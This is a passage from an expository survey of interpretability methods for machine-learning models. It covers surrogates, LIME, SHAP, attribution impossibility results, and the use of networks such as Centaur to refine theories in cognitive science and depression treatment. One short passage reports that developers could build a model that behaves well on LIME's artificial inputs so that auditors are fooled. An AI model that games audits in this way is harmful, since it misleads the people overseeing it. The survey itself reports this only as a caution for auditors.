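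Suppose, for example, that a tool's score is the square of the number of past arrests, and that three defendants have 0, 1 and 4 arrests. Their scores are 0, 1 and 16. If the first and third defendants belong to one group and the second to another, the formula "4 × arrests, minus 3 for the second group" reproduces all three scores, even though the tool has no information about groups.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

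Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user may not know when. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, or the black box it is supposed to explain.

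She adds that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influence a prediction, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a picture of a dog. A poor explanation also leaves the user with two models to check for faults instead of one.

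She recommends using an interpretable model from the start. She reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. She also recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Even an interpretable model such as a decision tree can give misleading explanations, as Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. Suppose a hospital admits anyone with a fever or low oxygen, and its tree checks for fever first. For a patient with low oxygen and no fever, the path through the tree is "no fever, low oxygen, so admit". But the hospital would admit this patient with or without a fever. Such redundant conditions can make up a large part of a long path. Still, a reader can find them by examining the tree alone, which is easier than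 checking a surrogate against a network.

### Uses that can tolerate some error

Rudin's argument is most convincing for a surrogate of the whole model. A local explanation only has to match the model near one input. The tangent at (1, 2) correctly describes small changes there, although it cannot replace the model x₁ × x₂. Covering all inputs would require a different tangent for each one, and such a long list would not be readable. The original model is therefore still necessary, even if every explanation is accurate within its neighbourhood. The user also has to know where that neighbourhood ends, and LIME does not provide a guaranteed boundary.

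In science, researchers may need the original model to find a better simple one. Craven and Shavlik's trees for heart disease were seven percentage points more accurate than the best tree trained on the data alone. The large ensemble behind the compact V4 models supplied their training examples, although nobody needs it for prediction any more, as Rudin would expect. Rudin accepts that uninterpretable models can be useful during research, for example to find out how accurate a model could be.

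A scientist can also use a less faithful surrogate as a hypothesis about the brain. Suppose a surrogate of a network suggests that a neuron subtracts one signal from another. If an experimenter blocks the second signal and the neuron responds more strongly, the result supports the hypothesis even if the surrogate matches the network only 80 per cent of the time. If the response does not change, low fidelity makes the result hard to interpret, because the surrogate may have misrepresented the network or the network may have misrepresented the neuron.

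An auditor may need only a clue to what is wrong with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right for 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. Another version, trained after people had removed many of the irrelevant features, was right for 88.6 per cent of the held-out posts and 69.0 per cent of the web pages. A researcher who compared the two only on the held-out posts would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

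In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Asking the same students twice may have contributed to the change, but the explanations did correctly show that the classifier relied on snow.

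Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, cite the COMPAS analysis as evidence that outsiders can investigate a proprietary model, though they do not defend its quality. They describe surrogates as useful but usually low in fidelity, and recommend checking them with methods that work directly on the original model. One of their surrogates was a linear model of how a decision tree scored customers who were late with their payments. It accounted for only 73 per cent of the variance in the tree's predictions, even though the tree was simple enough for anyone to read.

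These positions are compatible if an audit has two stages. First, a surrogate can suggest that a model uses race. The auditor can then change the recorded race in many real cases and run the model again. If the scores stay the same, the model does not use that field directly. However, outsiders cannot always run the model. Hall and colleagues also warn that developers can manipulate explanations to make a harmful model look acceptable. LIME's altered inputs often look artificial, so a dishonest developer could build a model that behaves well on them and badly on real ones.

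### Methods that disagree

LIME is one of many attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to a prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

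The data scientists did not expect the scores themselves to match, because different methods use different scales. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose one method lists income, age and debt as the top three reasons for refusing a loan, while another lists debt, income and postcode. Income and debt appear in both lists, so the agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure, which counts only features in the same position, gives zero. In tests with four datasets, six attribution methods and eight predictive models, the explanations often disagreed.

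The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 2), the slopes are 2 and 1, so a small increase in x₁ has twice the effect of the same increase in x₂. SHAP instead divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. With a baseline of (0, 0), adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 2, whichever comes first, so each feature scores 1. The slopes and the SHAP scores are both correct, but only the slopes show the effect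 of a small change.

### House prices

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) splits a network's output into contributions from each input. In a one-layer network, each contribution is the input multiplied by its weight. For example, inputs of 6, 6 and 10 with weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 contribute 0.6, −1.2 and 4, which add up to the output of 3.4. In a deeper network, the method carries these contributions forward from layer to layer. The paper applies the method to the Boston housing data, which describe typical home prices in different areas.

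For one area, the network predicted a price of about $29,060. The average number of rooms contributed about +$71,700, the number of pupils per teacher about −$25,000, and the share of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status" about −$8,600. But when Oh applied SHAP to the same prediction, the "lower status" share contributed about +$2,100.

The signs are probably opposite because the two methods use different baselines. SHAP compares the area with the average area, whereas Oh's method compares each input with zero. Suppose that every percentage point of the feature lowers the price by $500, and that the average area has 12 per cent and this one has 8. The feature then lowers the price by $4,000 compared with zero, but raises it by $2,000 compared with the average area. Reports of such contributions should therefore name the baseline.

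A second reversal is harder to explain. Oh also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the same prices. His method works only for neural networks, so he trained a new network to reproduce the forest's predictions and analysed that instead. In this analysis, the number of rooms lowered the predicted price of the same area. Oh takes this as a sign that the original network and the forest work differently.

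That may be true, but the negative sign comes from the surrogate, not directly from the forest. The correlation of about 0.97 between their predictions doesn't rule out a wrong sign. When features are correlated, as with the pairs of brain regions earlier, different weights can give nearly the same predictions, and even the sign of an effect can change. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, 3x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 3x₂ give the same output. The surrogate also leaves about 6 per cent of the variance in the forest's predictions unexplained. Changing the number of rooms in the forest's own input would show whether its predicted price rises or falls.

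In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out that when LIME or SHAP is applied to correlated features, several explanations can fit the model's behaviour near an input equally well, but at most one of them describes how the model reached its prediction.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at some common tasks. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline:

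sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chances of a loan. The difficulty appears even in models with a single feature, where completeness alone determines the attribution score. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and all three models below give 0 at the baseline.

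| | Slope from 0 to 0.5 | Slope beyond 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| Model B | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| Model C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |

A user who sees a score of 2 cannot tell whether it came from A or B. If they always answer "the output will rise", they are right about A and wrong about B. A coin toss is right half the time about each model, and no rule based on the score can beat that on both. A score of 0 only means that the output at 1 equals the output at the baseline, and the model may be very steep in between. The same problems arise in models that add up many features, because linearity gives each feature the score it would have alone.

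The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain pairs like A and B. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight segments. Linear models do not meet it because their slope is the same everywhere, so a score does reveal the direction of the effect.

This worst-case result doesn't imply that SHAP gives the wrong direction for most real predictions, and a network trained on real data may be much smoother than model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, but values near zero don't justify that conclusion in general.

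Their alternative is to state the question precisely and run the model repeatedly. For model B, the outputs at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 2.2, 2 and 1.8, so three runs show that the output falls as the input rises. Questions that involve many features at once can take far more runs. Testing all combinations of five values for each of ten features takes almost ten million. The user therefore has to decide which changes matter before starting, a decision that an attribution method seems to make unnecessary.

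### Explanations that take part in the prediction

Another response is to make the explanation part of the model. Lobet and Chiaromonte designed networks that compute a separate set of coefficients for every input and then form a weighted sum:

prediction = constant + Σ coefficient_j(x) × feature_j

For a picture, the features can be the pixels. The model uses the coefficients themselves to make its prediction, not a reconstruction made afterward, so this step has no fidelity to measure. But a neural network computes the coefficients, and the formula does not explain why a pixel received a high one.

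The coefficients can also be meaningless. In one version, the network classified artificial pictures of shapes accurately, but its coefficients located the shapes hardly better than chance. The network's early layers had already identified the shape, and the coefficients only encoded the result. Other versions with a component designed to preserve spatial structure produced coefficients that did highlight the shapes.

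The replacement models mentioned earlier, which run on a language model's sparse features instead of its activations, are also surrogates. They can lose a lot of fidelity, as the test with GPT-4 showed.

Adding the reconstruction error, x − x̂, to the reconstructed activations restores the original output. The replacement then matches the original on that input by definition, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Suppose the model's score for the next word is 5, of which labelled features supply 3 and the error supplies 2. The labelled features account for 60 per cent of the score, and the rest has no description. If a researcher switches off a feature but keeps the old error, the result may differ from that of the same change in the original model, where the change might also have altered what the error represents. Comparing the effects of such changes in both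 models is therefore a better test than comparing their outputs on unaltered text.

### Measuring fidelity where it matters

A surrogate does not reduce the original model's accuracy. Its drawback is that it differs from the original model, and a single average can hide how much. Suppose a surrogate matches a network on 940 of 950 ordinary patients but on only 20 of 50 patients with asthma. Its overall fidelity is 96 per cent, but a doctor treating someone with asthma needs the figure for those patients, which is 40 per cent.

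A surrogate may also have high fidelity without showing how the network makes its predictions. If a network predicts "low risk" for 95 per cent of patients, a surrogate that always predicts "low risk" matches it 95 per cent of the time, but never for the other 5 per cent, for whom a warning would be most useful. Researchers should therefore compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of this constant prediction, and report it separately for each category the network predicts.

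The test cases should also resemble the cases people will use the explanation for. If a doctor wants to know why a patient received a warning, the surrogate has to match the network on similar patients. If the doctor wants to know what would happen if the treatment changed, the researcher has to make that change in the inputs of both models and compare the results. Even a perfect match would only show what the network predicts, not whether the treatment would help the patient.

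## Can an accurate network help to find a better theory?

A theorist can use an accurate network without explaining how it works. The network's predictions show how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Comparing them case by case with a theory's predictions shows where the theory goes wrong. Once the theorist has repaired the theory, they can discard the network.

### How much a theory leaves out

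Suppose that people choose between two options, and that a researcher scores models by their log-likelihood per choice. This is the score that Dezfouli and colleagues used, but with the opposite sign, so higher is better. Guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. If a theory scores −0.50 and a network −0.44, then

theory's share = (−0.50 + 0.693) / (−0.44 + 0.693) = 0.193 / 0.253 = 0.76

The theory achieves about 76 per cent of the network's improvement over chance. This comparison helps the researcher decide whether the theory needs further revision.

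The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given the randomness in people's choices. The network is a model, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the network's true score. It may be higher if the network had too little training data, or if its inputs left out something that affects choices, such as response times. If the ceiling is −0.40, the theory's share is only 0.193 / 0.293, or 66 per cent.

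One way to check a network is to enlarge it until its predictions stop improving. For this check, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained 25 networks with 5 to 80 hidden layers. A plateau makes it less likely that the network is too small, but a different kind of network or additional inputs could still predict better.

If many people answer the same question, a researcher can also estimate the ceiling from above by predicting the most common answer to each question. This estimate is too high if the researcher tests the predictions on the same answers used to make them. For example, if three people answer by tossing a coin, the most common answer matches on average 75 per cent of their answers, while a prediction made in advance would match only 50 per cent.

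### Scientific regret minimisation

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a procedure for improving a theory with the help of a network:

1. Train a network on a large set of human choices.
2. Fit the theory to the same choices.
3. Find the cases where the two predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these cases have in common and add a term for it to the theory.
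5. Refit the theory, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test the new effects in a separate experiment.

The obvious alternative is to compare the theory directly with the data, but in a large dataset the biggest errors are mostly noise. If f is the true average response to a case, g the theory's prediction and y the recorded response, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise variance

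Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 10,000 cases. About 27 of them will be off by more than 0.3 by chance, and a real error of 0.2 in the theory will be hard to find among them. Comparing the theory with the network instead of the data removes the noise but adds the network's own errors, so it works better only if there is enough data to make those errors small. Agrawal and colleagues' rule of thumb was to wait until the network predicted better than the theory.

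They applied the procedure to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and the participant decided which. Their theory gave each side a value:

value = Σ (utility of a character × number of such characters) + Σ weights of the principles that apply

The characters included girls, doctors and dogs. The two principles were a penalty if saving a side required the car to swerve and a penalty if that side was crossing illegally. The greater a side's advantage in value, the more likely people should be to save it.

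The largest difference between the theory and the data was misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants let the car kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the people. With 649 participants, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the data for that dilemma were probably faulty. A theorist who relied on them would have tried to explain a preference for pets that probably did not exist.

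The dilemmas on which the theory and the network differed most were more useful. In these, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. Most participants chose to swerve, but the theory often predicted that they would not, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in utility between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a principle that people come before animals, whatever the other circumstances. They added other principles in the same way, and then combinations of them.

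| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts, such as people and animals, or young and old | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Predicting the most common answer to each dilemma gave 80.4 per cent, so there may be a little more to find.

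The theory eventually matched the network, but it needed many more terms to gain 1.2 percentage points. The new experiments are better evidence that some of these terms describe something real. For example, the theory had predicted choices between criminals and animals badly until the researchers stopped applying the rule that people come before animals. In a preregistered experiment, new participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog, and they saved the person 11 to 28 per cent less often when that person was a criminal.

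Another experiment was about children who cross illegally. The revised theory implied that participants would be more lenient towards a child alone than towards a child with an adult. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none.

The procedure depends on a person to recognise what the badly predicted cases have in common. Agrawal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a researcher can reject a pattern that makes no psychological sense. They also acknowledge that they never questioned the form of the theory, in which each side's value is a sum. Adding terms to that sum could not show that people decide in some entirely different way.

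### A theory of planning

The same approach was less successful with a board game. Kuperwajs and colleagues studied 10.9 million games of four-in-a-row, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a board of 4 by 9 squares, that people had played against a computer in a mobile app. In their theory, a player scores each position based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, then looks several moves ahead and drops moves that appear poor. The player also misses some patterns at random through inattention.

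Earlier studies had refined and tested this theory, but it still predicted only 34.9 per cent of moves, compared with 41.7 per cent for the best network. Their log-likelihoods per move were −2.17 and −1.87, respectively. Comparing the theory directly with the data would have helped little, because most positions after the opening occurred only once. Many of the theory's worst errors were on moves that the network could not predict either, such as when a player overlooked an immediate win.

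The researchers inspected the positions where the theory and the network disagreed most, and tried three changes:

- Players often open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding this preference improved the predictions very slightly.
- The theory often failed to block an opponent who was about to win. Attacking moves elsewhere scored so highly that the search dropped the blocking move before examining its consequences. Adding a weight for the opponent's immediate threats corrected this.
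- Players seemed to value some patterns near the edge that had no room to become four in a row. Adding these patterns corrected the positions that had suggested the change, but made the predictions slightly worse overall.

The version with the first two changes was the best. It improved the log-likelihood by 0.031, about a tenth of the 0.30 gap, and left the rest unexplained. The problem with blocking moves would have been very hard to find without the network, because it arose from an interaction between two parts of the theory. But a network can only show where a theory fails, and the proposed repair may still be wrong, as the third change was.

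### Replacing one assumption at a time

A researcher can also replace one part of a theory with a small network and see how much the predictions improve, instead of looking for patterns in the errors. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) does this for choices between gambles. The researchers collected choices for 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset.

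The starting point was expected utility theory, which gives a gamble the value

V = Σ u(x) × p

In this equation, x is a possible payoff, p is its probability, and u is a curve describing how much people value each amount. If u is the square root, a 50 per cent chance of $100 has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25 for certain. Theorists have proposed many formulas for u. Peterson and colleagues instead had a network learn the best curve while keeping the rest of the equation. They then relaxed the other assumptions step by step. The accuracies below are the percentages of problems in which a model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

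| What the model can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| How people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| How people value payoffs and weigh probabilities | 82.33% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The second row corresponds to prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities. The researchers tested a model between the second and third rows that could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. Measured by squared error, it improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. The largest improvement came from no longer requiring separate values, which suggests that how much people value a gamble depends on the alternative. In further tests, most of this effect came from the payoffs. Predictions improved markedly when a payoff's value could depend on the payoffs of both gambles,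 but only slightly when it could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for a readable model with this property. They found large differences between older theories and the best network when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when one gamble offered a likely loss and the other was very uncertain. Their new model has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, and mixes them differently for each problem. One payoff curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. If one gamble is clearly better, the model predicts a fixed probability of choosing the worse one.

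This model reached 84.15 per cent, close to the unrestricted network, and needed less data. It is only partly readable because, although anyone can plot the four curves, two neural networks determine how to mix them. The researchers had to analyse these networks separately, and found that the mix of payoff curves depended mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs varied.

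If replacing an assumption doesn't improve a model's predictions, that is only weak evidence that the assumption was correct. The most flexible version of the equation, in which both curves could depend on everything about both gambles, predicted no better than more restricted versions. Peterson and colleagues think it probably had too many parameters for the data. With datasets as small as those of earlier studies, theories devised by people tended to predict better than learned ones.

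### Hybrid models of learning

The same idea works for the two-option task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Eckstein and colleagues that combined neural networks with cognitive models. A researcher can start from Q-learning and let a small network learn the update rule, which takes the old value and the reward and produces the new value. The researcher can then give the network more information at each step. The scores here are invented.

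| Information available to the update rule | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|
| Old value and reward, with Q-learning's equation | −0.500 |
| Old value and reward, with a learned rule | −0.490 |
| The value of the other option as well | −0.485 |
| A memory of earlier rewards as well | −0.450 |
| Everything (an unrestricted recurrent network) | −0.440 |

The memory accounts for 0.035 of the 0.060 gap. A theorist would conclude that Q-learning's main fault is its assumption that a single number per option summarises the past, rather than the shape of its equation. The learned rule without memory has only two inputs, so the theorist can also plot it and compare it with Q-learning's straight line.

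The size of each gain can depend on the order of the replacements. If the other option's value and the memory carry some of the same information, the gain from that information will appear with whichever is added first. Testing each addition alone as well as in sequence would reveal the overlap. A more general limitation, raised in the 2026 paper, is that people choose the structure of such models in advance. If none of the parts corresponds to the missing mechanism, the gains will not identify it.

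### Searching for equations and programs

A learned rule is still a network, and someone has to turn it into a theory. Sparse regression can produce an equation. The researcher lists possible terms, such as r, Q, Q² and r × Q, and the method looks for a combination that predicts the change in Q well with few terms. Suppose it finds

change in Q = 0.5r − 0.3Q − 0.2rQ

The change is 0.5 × (1 − Q) after a reward (r = 1) and −0.3Q without one (r = 0). This person therefore has a higher learning rate after a reward (0.5) than without one (0.3). Ordinary Q-learning has the same learning rate in both cases, so its equation has no rQ term.

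Nobody can observe Q, so the SPICE method, introduced in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, first fits a recurrent network to the behaviour and then looks for sparse equations. These equations can contain only terms from the researcher's list, and the data may not distinguish between some of them. For example, r and r² are identical when r is always 0 or 1.

A computer program can express more kinds of theory than a short list of terms. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a language model to write such programs. They adapted FunSearch, a tool that improves programs by a kind of artificial evolution:

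1. Start with a simple program that predicts choices.
2. Fit its parameters to the behaviour and score it by the likelihood of the choices.
3. Give good programs to the language model and have it write new variants.
4. Score the variants, keep the best ones and repeat.

Castro and colleagues used data from three species on a reward-learning task. For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive model, even though modellers had worked on this task for years. The researchers could interpret the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals learn. *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a social media thread about the study, adds that choices generated by the programs had the scientifically important features of the real ones.

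According to the same thread, the programs show a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and the researchers chose the final ones mostly for accuracy. A theorist could pick a simpler program that predicts slightly less well. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a newer method, DataDIVER, which searches for short programs that are simple and accurate.

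Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models*, also had language models write cognitive models. The cognitive models matched or surpassed the best ones in the literature on several kinds of task. But a language model's training data may describe those tasks, so an apparent discovery could be a published theory that the model has memorised. Rmus and colleagues ran control experiments on this problem and also tested whether the method could recover the correct model from simulated data.

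The best-scoring program among thousands also needs a final test on choices that were not used in the search. A program that passes can be accurate and readable but still psychologically implausible. The 2026 paper on structurally plausible models therefore adds evaluation steps that human modellers usually carry out themselves.

### Centaur

Scientific regret minimisation usually requires a dataset large enough to train an accurate network, and most psychology experiments are far too small. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, proposed using one model for many experiments. They collected Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and described every experiment in ordinary language. They then created a model called Centaur by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion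 parameters, to predict the participants' responses. The training left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones, which increased the total by 0.15 per cent.

Centaur's log-likelihood per response was −0.44 on participants whose data it was not trained on. Cognitive models designed for the particular experiments scored −0.56, and Llama without the additional training scored −0.58. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

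Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that were not in Psych-101. In a familiar task whose story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored −0.51 and the cognitive model −0.61. In a bandit task with three options, the scores were −0.42 and −0.98. Guessing among three options scores −1.10, so little of what the cognitive model had learned carried over to this task, which partly explains the large difference.

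Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a theory. In an earlier experiment, fewer than 100 participants had chosen between two products rated by four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that participants chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for models that fit well with few parameters. The new model's AIC was 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

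The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In one, product A had positive ratings from the first and fourth experts, and product B from the second, third and fourth. The participant chose A, which had fewer positive ratings but the support of the most reliable expert. The other cases were similar, so they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The AIC fell to 71.7, and the readable model now fitted as well as Centaur. But the researchers had looked at these choices while designing the model, so a new experiment would be a fairer test.

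### A model of behaviour or of cognition?

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could model any behavioural data, including data that do not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Binz and colleagues assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism here means judging a system by what it does, regardless of how it does it. If only the outputs count, a system that thinks can receive the same score as one that does not.

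Binz and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the original article. They had Centaur predict moves in economic games, and it was right 64 per cent of the time for human players but only 35 per cent for artificial players with matched statistics. Centaur therefore does not predict just any behaviour, although a similar model trained on artificial players might predict theirs. Binz and colleagues also describe a predictive model as a first step and turning it into a unified theory as the next, so they concede that Centaur is not yet such a theory. Scientific regret minimisation does not require one, because it needs only accurate predictions.

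A more practical concern is that Centaur may rely on shortcuts. Many people repeat their choices or alternate between options, so a model could predict well from the sequence of past choices without using the rest of the task. In earlier tests, each covering four experiments, models like Centaur kept most of their accuracy without the instructions, or when given only the past choices.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, from August 2026, tests this on more experiments. The researchers trained fourteen language models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, on Psych-101. They removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and calculated

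share retained = (score with altered text − chance) / (score with full text − chance)

The share here is calculated in the same way as the theory's share at the start, with the altered text in place of the theory. Eight of the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over chance when the researchers removed the instructions. When the researchers replaced the details of what participants saw and the outcomes they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the share was −12 per cent, which is worse than guessing. It was −26 per cent when the text contained only the past choices.

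The models therefore depended on the details of the task when they were available. The test does not show how predictable people are from their past choices alone, because the altered texts were unlike anything in the training data. Training a model only on past choices would measure that.

Model size mattered little for predicting held-out participants in familiar experiments. With enough trainable parameters added, a 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, larger models predicted clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices did better than the best language model without that training.

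The researchers do not regard their models as theories. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling, but only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. On an unfamiliar task, the network may score far below the true ceiling, so a theory that matches its score could still miss most of what is predictable.

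## Do the explanations hold up when people act on them?

An explanation can match a model closely and still mislead a doctor who relies on it. A treatment based on the explanation has to work as expected, and the doctor has to notice when the explanation is wrong. Deep brain stimulation for depression is a good test because the same implant can record brain activity and change it. Fellous and colleagues had this kind of treatment in mind in 2019, and one of them, the neurologist Helen Mayberg, later helped run the study that comes closest to what they proposed.

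### A signal of recovery from depression

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver regular electrical pulses. One target for severe depression is the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. Patients recover at different speeds, and their moods fluctuate. After a bad week, a psychiatrist must decide whether the patient is relapsing and needs a higher voltage, or is going through ordinary distress that will pass. The usual measure, the Hamilton scale, rates symptoms from an interview, and the score can rise in either case.

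In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) looked for a brain signal that could distinguish the two. They treated ten patients with treatment-resistant depression. After 24 weeks of stimulation, the average Hamilton score had fallen from 22.3 to 7.3. Nine patients had improved by more than half, and seven were in remission. The study had no sham-stimulation group, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the treatment.

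Six patients had usable recordings. Five of them recovered in the typical way, and the researchers kept the sixth, who relapsed, for a separate test. They recorded each patient for about 15 minutes a week and analysed the half in which stimulation was off. They described every ten seconds of the recording by 20 numbers, which included the strength of brain rhythms in six frequency bands on each side of the brain. The analysis then had four steps:

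1. Label the first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and the last four "stable response".
2. Train a neural network to tell the two periods apart.
3. Train a second model, called a generative causal explainer, to compress the 20 numbers into a few components and rebuild them from these. One component has to carry the information that determines the classifier's answer.
4. Vary this component and see which of the rebuilt numbers change.

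When the researchers trained the classifier on four patients and tested it on the fifth, its average AUC was 0.87. The explainer is an approximate model built solely for explanation. Its training maximises

quality of the reconstruction + λ × information the component carries about the classifier's output

The first term alone would give an ordinary autoencoder, whose components need not have anything to do with depression. The second term concentrates the information the classifier relies on into one component. To check this, the researchers scrambled each component in turn, and only scrambling the chosen one made the classifier worse. The word "causal" in the explainer's name refers only to this effect on the classifier.

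Moving the component from "sick" to "stable response" strengthened many rhythms. The largest increases were in the left alpha and low beta bands, in high beta on both sides, and in right gamma, which together cover 8 to 40 cycles per second. Scrambling groups of the original features identified a similar set.

The researchers then used the component to follow the same five patients from week to week. It matched the Hamilton scale more than 90 per cent of the time on whether a patient had reached a stable response, with an AUC of 0.94. This test was less demanding than the first because the explainer had already learned from these patients' early and late recordings.

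### What the recordings show about cause

In the five typical patients, the "sick" weeks came first, so anything that changes steadily in the months after surgery, such as the tissue around the electrodes, could also distinguish them from the later weeks. The sixth patient began the stimulation phase almost free of symptoms and then relapsed. That patient's signal crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, five weeks before the Hamilton score did. A steady change after surgery would not have produced this pattern.

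Over the 24 weeks, the signal matched the Hamilton scale for this patient 75 per cent of the time. Assuming weekly readings, the two differed in six weeks, and the signal's five-week lead could account for most of these, since an early warning counts as an error when the signal is judged against a clinical score that changes later. But a psychiatrist watching the signal in week 12 could not have known whether it was a warning or a false alarm, and one relapse is too few to show how often each occurs.

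The closest thing to an intervention in the study was a change of dose. Psychiatrists raised the voltage eight times in the patients analysed. In the following week, the signal moved towards recovery by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Hamilton scores showed no consistent change. This suggests that stimulation affects the signal, but at least three causal arrangements would fit:

- Stimulation changes the signal, and the activity behind it improves the patient's mood.
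- Stimulation improves mood in some other way, and the signal reflects the improvement.
- Stimulation affects the signal and mood separately.

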